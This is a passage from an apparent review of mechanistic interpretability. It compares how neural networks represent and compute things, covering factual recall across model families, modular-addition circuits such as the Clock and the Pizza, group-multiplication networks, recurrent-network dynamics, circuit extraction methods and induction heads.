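Researchers patched the vector for one shape from an image with two shapes into an image containing only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such vectors. In the last layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect. For the CLS token, probes passed 90% by the middle layers, while patching worked only in the final ones. This is one small model, but it shows that the layer where a probe works best need not be the layer where the model uses the information.

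A comparison between models should therefore use the same measure in both. If a probe locates the city at layer 20 of one model and ablation locates it at layer 8 of another, the difference may come entirely from the methods.

### Factual recall in 17 models

Even two kinds of intervention can give conflicting results, as research on factual recall shows. Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023) studied GPT models and developed what became the standard account. Early MLP blocks add facts about the subject at its last token ("Tower" in "Eiffel Tower"), and attention in later layers moves the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Choe and colleagues tested whether this holds in other model families, using 100 facts that each model could complete.

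Their first intervention was restoration, the kind of patching that adds noise to the subject and then returns one component to its clean state. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer is that component's indirect effect. If noise lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.1 and restoring one MLP block raises it to 0.4, the block has an indirect effect of 0.3. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLP blocks had the largest effects at the last subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, early attention had a notably large effect.

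Severing measures how much of this recovery depends on one type of component. Choe and colleagues again restored the state at a layer, but kept either the attention output or the MLP output at its noisy value. For example, a fall in the indirect effect from 0.3 to 0.06 is an 80% drop. The table shows the drop when they severed each component at the single layer where its effects were most concentrated.

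| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

So the two interventions conflict. Restoration suggests that attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, while severing suggests the reverse.

Because attention can route information around a blocked layer, Choe and colleagues then used a harsher intervention, knockout, which sets the attention or MLP output at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They measured what share of the model's top 50 output tokens were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia passages about it. Knocking out early attention greatly reduced this share in Qwen but not in GPT-2 XL or LLaMA-3.2-1B, where knocking out early MLP blocks had the largest effect. They conclude that in Qwen-based models, early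 attention contributes more to recall than the MLP blocks do.

The knockout result supports a real difference between the families, but it doesn't settle the conflict. Knockout differs from severing in the number of layers, the replacement value and the outcome measured (producing words related to the Eiffel Tower is different from answering "Paris"). Any of these differences could explain why attention now appears important.

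These results also do not show that attention stores the facts. Restoring attention's clean output also restores information about which subject the prompt named, and later MLP blocks could use this to look up the answer. That would explain both the large restoration effect and the heavy damage from severing MLP blocks. Choe and colleagues tested whether attention mattered only because it joins the parts of a long name. For single-token subjects, early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen than in GPT models. Name-joining is therefore an unlikely explanation, but attention could still be passing on the subject's identity in another form.

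The evidence also comes from fewer independent families than the list of 17 models suggests. The "DeepSeek" model in the main comparison is a Qwen model further trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so its agreement with Qwen does not show that a separately trained family works the same way. A LLaMA model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept the LLaMA pattern, which suggests that these models inherit the location of recall from their original training.

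There are exceptions within families too. Early attention contributed noticeably in GPT-2 Large, and one of the distilled Qwen models gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues examined MLP width, the number of attention heads, attention type, tokeniser and vocabulary size, but none consistently predicted where recall took place.

### Several routes to one fact

One reason why interventions disagree may be that a fact has no single location. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can answer:

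1. Copy the subject's activations at one layer into all higher layers, and find the earliest layer at which the model still answers correctly. No later processing of the subject is necessary.
2. Starting from the bottom, skip as many layers as possible. In the skipped layers, use activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel.
3. Keep only the layers without which the answer changes.

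For most facts, the search found several necessary layers, often with gaps between them, and the last of these layers was in the early to middle part of the network. When the researchers extended the search to deeper layers, they usually found at least one other set of layers that also produced the right answer.

The alternative sets show what the layers can do under intervention, not necessarily what they do in a normal run. Still, such backups could hide a component's importance when a researcher removes it. The study treats each layer as a whole. At that level LLaMA and Qwen look alike, but the study does not test whether Qwen relies more on attention.

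### When and where a simple head forms

Comparisons between Qwen and GPT cannot show how much location varies by chance. Trott measured this for one of the simplest kinds of component, heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. For each head h, he averaged the attention that each token gives to the one before it:

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1),

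where n is the number of tokens, A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to token i − 1, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

In models of all four sizes, strong heads of this kind appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. The curves of the highest head score over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores.

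The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

The contrast between timing and position may be smaller than the correlations suggest, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. A shift of one layer out of six is also modest. The timing results held up under another way of scoring the heads, but the position results did not. Trott measured only attention patterns, so it remains open whether the heads play the same role in each model.

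Even so, if changing only the seed can move a simple head by a layer, chance is enough to explain a one-layer gap between unrelated models. Larger gaps, such as the one Wilam reports between a Qwen and a DeepSeek code model, are harder to judge without several seeds of each model.

### Finding the right layer in a new model

A layer number is thus a poor thing to carry from one model to another, and a fraction of depth is only a starting point. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers usually either pick a middle layer by rule of thumb or train a probe at every layer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that the performance of its probes varied with depth in different ways in different models, and recommends choosing the layer for each model separately. For a probe or an edit that worked at layer 14 of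 a 28-layer model, a reasonable procedure in a 48-layer model would be:

1. Start with a wide window around the same fraction of depth, here perhaps layers 16 to 32. Extend it if landmarks such as the end of detokenisation suggest a different alignment.
2. For a probe, train one at each layer in the window and compare them on a small labelled set. With 200 examples and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so smaller differences between layers mean little.
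3. For steering or editing, intervene at each layer and measure the change in behaviour, along with any side effects. A probe's best layer is not a substitute for this test.
4. Fix the layer, then evaluate it on new examples. Otherwise the reported score benefits from having picked the best of many layers.

Even after a causal method has located a fact, researchers need to test separately where to edit it. Hochman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that the best layer to edit is often not the one causal methods identify. They suggest that an edit can work by changing any necessary step in the computation, wherever the model stores the fact. Choe and colleagues' advice to target attention in Qwen models is therefore a hypothesis to test with actual edits.

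Researchers may need to search a model's layers again after it is trained further. Wolfram and Schein found that Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar activations at all depths on ordinary web text, but that their later layers diverged on prompts containing instructions. A late-layer probe fitted to the original model may therefore fail on these prompts, which the tuned version was built to handle.

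## Comparing how it is computed: small networks that can be fully worked out

Nobody knows what a whole language model computes at every step, but researchers can come much closer with small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, (a + b) mod n, which means adding two whole numbers below n and keeping the remainder after division by n. On a clock face, where n is 12, 10 + 3 = 1. There are only n² possible inputs, so a researcher can test an explanation of the network on all of them.

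### Numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

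The transformer turns each number into an embedding, a vector of 128 learned entries. After grokking, these embeddings arranged the numbers on circles, with the number a at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n.

The whole number k, the circle's frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. With n = 12, they lie 30° apart when k = 1, as on a clock face, and 150° apart when k = 5. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Circles suit the task because adding n to a number changes neither its point on the circle nor its remainder.

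### The Clock and the Pizza

On a circle, a network can add two numbers by adding their angles. It has only the points' coordinates to work with, so it needs the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

Every term multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

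cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. On a single circle of 113 numbers, the runner-up scores 0.998, so the lead is tiny. Adding up the scores from several circles widens it, because a wrong answer that lies close to the right one on one circle usually lies far from it on another.

A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing the scores with this sum lowered the loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

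Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and found a second one. They trained a similar transformer to add modulo 59, but fixed its attention weights so that they were the same for every input. Attention could then add the two embeddings but not multiply them. This network also put the numbers on circles, and it took the midpoint of the two points:

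midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor points in the direction of half the angle the network needs. The first can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. To find the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is approximately

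|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two inputs.

On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1. The Clock adds the angles 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle for 1. The Pizza averages the points for 10 and 3, (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), to get (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°. It then computes |0.25| − |0.07| = 0.18, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.09. The score for answer c is 0.18 cos(30°c) + 0.09 sin(30°c), which is 0.206 for c = 1, 0.183 for c = 0 and 0.174 for c = 2. The Pizza therefore also answers 1, but by a much smaller margin than the Clock, whose scores for the same answers are 1, 0.87 and 0.87.

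| Sum modulo 12 | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: angle of the midpoint | Pizza: doubled angle | Pizza: midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 30° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 390° = 30° | 15° | 30° | 0.26 |
| 4 + 9 = 1 | 390° = 30° | 195° | 390° = 30° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | none | none | 0 |

The last row shows the Pizza's weakness. Because 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about the answer. With an odd n such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, it got 33% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91%. The network also had three companion circles on which every angle was doubled,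 so that nearly opposite numbers became neighbours, and with these it reached 100%. A standard transformer needed only three circles to get every sum right.

### What decides which one appears

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart. The first is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. This should be low in a Pizza, because the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the standard one. The second measure, gradient symmetry, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses point in the same direction in a Pizza but generally not in a Clock. Gradient symmetry was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard one.

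Zhong and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers that blended fixed and standard attention. Networks with mostly standard attention learned the Clock and those with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of standard attention to learn the Clock. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks may combine the methods, using the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

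These results cover a minority of the networks. The embeddings of 34% of the one-layer transformers, and of 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the team's strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of how these networks compute their answers for future work.

### Matrices or cosets

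Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. A network trained on S₅ receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn, where the order matters, unlike in addition.

The method that Chughtai and colleagues proposed for all such groups replaces the Clock's angles with matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, with one representation per frequency. According to this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

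tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on seven groups. In their main S₅ network, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the output scores: the "sign" representation, which uses single numbers, and the "standard" one, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the product ρ(a)ρ(b) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 from uniform guessing. Over 50 seeds, networks usually learned these two representations, but some learned different ones or more than two, and none learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. The evidence was weakest for the multiplication itself. For the standard representation, the product explained only 11% of the neurons' variance, and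 the team did not work out in detail how ReLU neurons would multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but concluded instead that each neuron helps to test whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. One such coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

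Suppose the first rearrangement moves the card in place 1 to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to place 5. Together they move the card from place 1 to place 5 exactly when k = m. In one of Stander and colleagues' examples, a neuron gives the first rearrangement a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on k, and gives the second the opposite value depending on m. The two values cancel only when k = m. If their sum is positive, the neuron fires, which shows that the card doesn't end up in place 5. A negative sum also rules this out, but ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. Knowing whether the card moves from a given starting place to a given final place, for all 25 combinations, is enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

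Stander and colleagues analysed 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on rearrangements of six items. In the vast majority of neurons, the input from each rearrangement was almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both signs did no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a neuron respond to negative totals too, lowered the loss, which the coset account predicts but the matrix account does not.

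The team found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They also offered another explanation for the close fit between the output scores and Chughtai and colleagues' formula. If a network counts the cosets that contain both the right answer and c, the count correlates with the formula even though it never multiplies matrices.

### An account that joins the two

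Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. For the standard representation of S₅ there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions that the 4 × 4 matrices rearrange just as the group rearranges the cards. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, b and b′. Its inputs from the rearrangements x and y are

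bᵀρ(x)a and −aᵀρ(y)b′,

where the vector a is the same for all the neurons in the circuit. Each input is a weighted sum of the entries of a representation matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported. It also takes at most five values, because ρ(x)ᵀb is always one of the five vectors, and this makes it constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. Wu and colleagues proved that an input with both properties must have this form.

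The account also explains why networks learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than another representation with 4 × 4 matrices, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The smallest suitable set for the other representation has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the representations of S₅, the size of this smallest set predicts how often networks learn each one, whereas the size of the matrices does not.

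To test how complete the explanation was, the team turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a trained network:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its score for the right answer beats every other score.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must get all of them right.

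On 100 networks trained on S₅, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 inputs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It gave no accuracy guarantee for about half, and many of these did not fit the pattern, for example because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs of vectors. A similar program based only on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues say this is only weak evidence against the coset account, because their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

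More troublingly, when they repeated the coset interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, the results were in the same direction as before. A set of interventions can therefore produce results that fit a false explanation.

The teams disagreed about the algorithm even though they were studying the same kind of network. If one had trained on S₅ and the other on S₆, a reader could have concluded that the two tasks lead to different algorithms. A comparison of mechanisms, like one of locations, therefore has to use the same method of analysis on both networks. The networks in this case did differ in which representations they learned and, in Wu and colleagues' sample, in whether they had a complete circuit.

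### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

Two later papers try to unify the Clock and the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

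A neuron with frequency 11 in a network that adds modulo 66 responds to an input a with cos(2π × 11a/66) = cos(2πa/6), which depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6. Because 67 is prime, the pattern is only approximate in a network that adds modulo 67. Moving six places shifts the neuron's phase by 1/67 of a turn, so numbers six apart get almost the same response. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers linked by a few such steps an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to some of these sets, and with enough frequencies only the right answer fits them all.

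They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The highest possible score is m, so δ is the lead as a fraction of m. A 90% chance of a lead of one tenth of m requires five frequencies when n = 59 and nine when n = 5,900. The number of frequencies grows in proportion to log n, as does the number of remainders in the exact theorem.

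Tests on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers largely supported this account. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with n in Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs. With n = 66, networks favoured frequencies that give exact remainders. The exception was MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which used every available frequency, about n/2. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

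The agreement is on a general plan, and McCracken and colleagues present it that way. They define an abstract algorithm as a template that can be implemented in different ways, and compare it to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a list and another with a queue. They say that very different Pizza or Clock circuits could compute the features the algorithm needs. This is weak universality by the 2023 definitions, but it is more informative than most versions because it predicts how many frequencies a network will use.

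### Are the Clock and the Pizza the same circuit?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the networks labelled Clocks and Pizzas compute in the same way, and that the Clock as originally described does not occur in practice.

Two angles together define a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, while an answer is a point on a circle. Modular addition is therefore a map from a torus to a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ask how much of the torus survives in the first MLP layer, before ReLU. Most neurons there have an input of the form

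cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If φ = ψ in every neuron, this equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The neurons then depend only on the sum of the two points, which is twice the midpoint used in the Pizza algorithm, and these sums fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the layer preserves both angles and therefore the whole torus.

The team examined 703 networks of each of four designs. Transformers with standard attention, transformers with fixed attention and MLPs that add the two embeddings nearly always had matching shifts, but MLPs that receive the embeddings side by side did not. The team also analysed one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks. In the group of neurons shown, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc like the Pizza's.

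This is good evidence that many networks labelled Clocks work much more like Pizzas than the label suggests, but it does not show that the two kinds are the same. The paper's own statistics still show a very strong difference in gradient symmetry between standard and fixed attention, even though neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures separates every network. The team also found that some first-layer neurons in standard transformers receive a term that depends on a + b. Producing such a term requires the kind of multiplication the Clock relies on, though the team describes attention as a weak source of these terms.

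The numbers from 2023 also fit poorly with the claim that the Clock never occurs. If the output scores followed the Pizza formula exactly, the best-fitting Clock formula would explain

(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 81%

of their variance, since |cos| averages 2/π and cos² averages 1/2. It explained about 75% in the fixed-attention network, but 95% in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. That transformer's scores therefore depended less on a − b than a pure Pizza's would. Nanda and colleagues used different training settings and a larger n, which may be why.

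A high percentage alone does not show which method a network uses, because the Clock formula would score 81% even on a network that used the Pizza method perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on pictures of sums also combines periodic features by trigonometric identities. This extends the shared content to a very different kind of network, but telling the methods apart requires testing how the scores depend on a − b.

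Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hypothesise that all four designs compute the same map from torus to circle and differ only in their intermediate steps. This description is correct, but it explains little about mechanism, because any network that puts its inputs on circles and adds them correctly computes some version of that map. Comparing mechanisms means comparing the intermediate steps. As the researchers point out, a disc is a projection of the torus. The projection loses information because it sends every opposite pair to the centre, while a network that keeps the torus can still tell those pairs apart. So the two types differ in their intermediate steps, as the two XOR networks do.

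### Recurrent networks: different geometry, shared dynamics

The networks so far share much of their content but differ in mechanism. The reverse can seem to happen in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a state from each step to the next. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 of these networks on each of three tasks, covering four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 seeds.

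In one task, the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to remember the latest pulse on each, which gives 2³ = 8 possible combinations. The researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that stay the same when no input arrives. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube, and unstable ones that steered the state from one corner to another after a pulse.

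The team first compared the geometry of the networks' states using SVCCA, which grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. By this measure, trained and untrained networks of the same architecture could even be more alike than trained networks of different architectures. The team then compared the networks without using geometry. For each network, they drew a graph of its fixed points, with arrows showing how likely the state was to move from one to another. These graphs were very similar across architectures.

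The networks shared content as well as a mechanism, since all of them represented the same eight memories. They differed in how their states were laid out, which SVCCA measures. Networks can therefore have a low similarity score even when they share both content and dynamics.

The agreement on dynamics also has limits. The researchers excluded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These were less than 10% of the networks, but they were the ones that disagreed most plainly. Eight stable states are also an obvious solution to the task, so finding them in every architecture is less surprising than it would be for a task with many natural solutions.

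Later studies found more variety, which researchers call solution degeneracy. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions, though these fell into only a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for one task and one loss function. One feature, the relative independence of the neurons behind one of the rhythms, appeared in most training runs. The paper recommends checking many runs before treating any feature as part of the mechanism.

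*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests whether networks need fixed points by training them one after another and penalising each for activity that a linear map could predict from the activity of earlier networks. The resulting networks still solved the tasks, but they kept information in activity that changed over time instead of in fixed points. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions. The tasks therefore do not require the shared fixed points found in the 2019 study, which reflect a bias in ordinary training.

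### Stating the level of description

Whether two of these networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. For modular addition, the level of detail affects both how similar the networks appear and what a researcher could predict about a new one.

| Level of description | Do networks agree? | What it predicts about a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Several frequencies together single out the answer | Yes, in nearly all the designs tested | Roughly how many frequencies it will use |
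| The first layer keeps a disc or a torus | Mostly within a design, but not between all designs | Whether sums of nearly opposite numbers are fragile |
| How strongly the scores depend on a − b | Not always, even within one design | Which sums fail when only one circle is left |
| Which frequencies or representations it uses | No, they vary with the seed | Nothing without examining the network |

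Sun and Toneva proved that networks with the same outputs always agree at some level. A set of networks can all use the approximate Chinese remainder theorem and still use different circuits. Researchers should therefore choose the level before they compare networks, according to what they want to do with the result. Someone who plans to ablate part of a new network needs to know its frequencies, which agreement at the top level does not reveal.

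## Comparing how it is computed: circuits in language models

Language models are too large to understand completely, so researchers isolate the circuit for one narrow task. A common choice is indirect object identification (IOI), the sentence-completion task on which Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with Pythia. For example, after "Mary and John sat down to eat, and John passed the salt to", the model should prefer "Mary". If two models have the same circuit for this task, they presumably perform it in the same way. However, extraction itself also introduces variation, sometimes more than there seems to be between the models.

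### How to extract a circuit

The usual starting point is a graph of the whole model. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Since every component can read everything written before it, there are a great many edges (80,581 in Pythia-1.4B). A researcher then looks for the few that matter:

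1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. In the example, Mary would pass the salt instead of John.
2. Run the model on both and store all the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but send the corrupted activation along one edge. Measure how much the output changes.
4. Discard the edge if the change is below a chosen threshold. Continue with the next edge.

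The ACDC method follows these steps almost exactly. EAP-IG is faster because it estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the model's score, with the gradient averaged over several points between the two inputs. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest estimates as the circuit. They check that the circuit still does the task when everything outside it carries corrupted activations, and that the model fails without it.

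Neither method guarantees a unique result. Suppose that heads P and Q both copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence and that either is enough. If ACDC tests P first, it removes P because doing so changes nothing, and it must then keep Q. If it tests Q first, it keeps P instead. A model with ten such pairs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good circuits. Two of them picked at random would differ on five pairs on average, although they describe the same model doing the same thing.

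### Overlap, roles and transfer

The simplest comparison between two circuits is their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges (or nodes) they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the example with ten pairs it would be about 5/15, or 0.33. This score also has a null baseline. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction f of the edges have an expected overlap of roughly

f / (2 − f),

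which is 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the edges and 0.005 for circuits with 1%.

Overlap is only meaningful within one model, or between models fine-tuned from the same parent. Separately trained models have no common numbering for their heads, so researchers have to match components by role. They might look for heads that attend to the previous token, or for "name movers", which attend to the correct name in an IOI sentence and copy it to the output.

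A third option is to test whether a circuit transfers, by extracting it under one condition, such as sentences with common words, and checking whether it still works under another, such as sentences with rare words. This too has to be done within a single model. For a similar comparison between two models, one can ablate the components with a given role in each and check whether the behaviour is impaired in the same way.

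### Induction heads as the best case

Induction heads are the strongest example of a recurring circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, during a short phase visible as a bump in the training loss. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text improved sharply in the same phase. An architectural change that shifted when induction heads could form also shifted when this improvement happened.

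Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads only by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The mechanism is known in detail only for small models without MLP blocks, where one head copies information from each token to the next and a second head uses it to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They rated their causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as strong for small models. For large models they rated the evidence as medium and partly correlational, and argued from the smooth trend across sizes that the mechanism was probably the same.

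So the head's role recurs very widely, and it is reasonable to infer that larger transformers use the two-step mechanism. Other roles recur as well. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists successor heads, which raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", and heads that detect duplicated tokens, but it describes the results on circuit universality as mixed.

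### The same roles in different heads

A role can also pass from one head to another while a single model trains. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Their four tasks included IOI and "greater-than", in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

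In most models, induction heads appeared soon after two billion training tokens, and name movers appeared between two and eight billion, whatever the model's size. The models learned the corresponding tasks at about the same time. After that, individual heads often performed their role more weakly or stopped performing it, yet performance on the task didn't fall. Tigges and colleagues conclude that other heads take over and the overall algorithm stays the same. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, although larger models used more components for it.

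This is weak universality in the 2023 sense. It is useful because someone who knows the roles in a small Pythia model knows what to look for in a large one. The finding covers one family of models, all trained on the same data.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention heads vary when only the random seed changes. They trained 26 small architectures, most of them 50 times each. They then matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy, comparing attention patterns by cosine similarity over 100 prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of the best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in most of the deeper designs. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

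These scores have no null baseline, so some of the extra stability in early and late layers may come from chance matches. Bali and colleagues found that heads in those layers also resemble the other heads in their own layer, so almost any candidate would match them well. Heads in the middle layers are more distinctive and harder to match by chance. Still, the middle layers of two copies clearly differ in how they distribute functions across heads, which is a good reason not to expect a head-by-head correspondence between models that differ in more than the seed.

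In the deeper models, switching to AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads noticeably more reproducible but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories using different optimisers could therefore get different degrees of universality from the same architecture and data.

### Induction without attention

Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't contain an induction head in the usual sense, but it does complete repeated patterns. Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of Mamba's features with Pythia's was discussed earlier, also traced how it does this. For example, a text might contain "Ada Lovelace wrote" and later "Ada" again, with each word assumed to be one token.

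| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Join "Ada" and "Lovelace" | A head at "Lovelace" copies information from the previous token | A convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, joins them at "wrote" |
| Store the pair | In the activations at "Lovelace" | In the running memory, mainly that of layer 17 of 24 |
| Use it at the second "Ada" | The induction head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it | The model reads "Lovelace" out of the memory |

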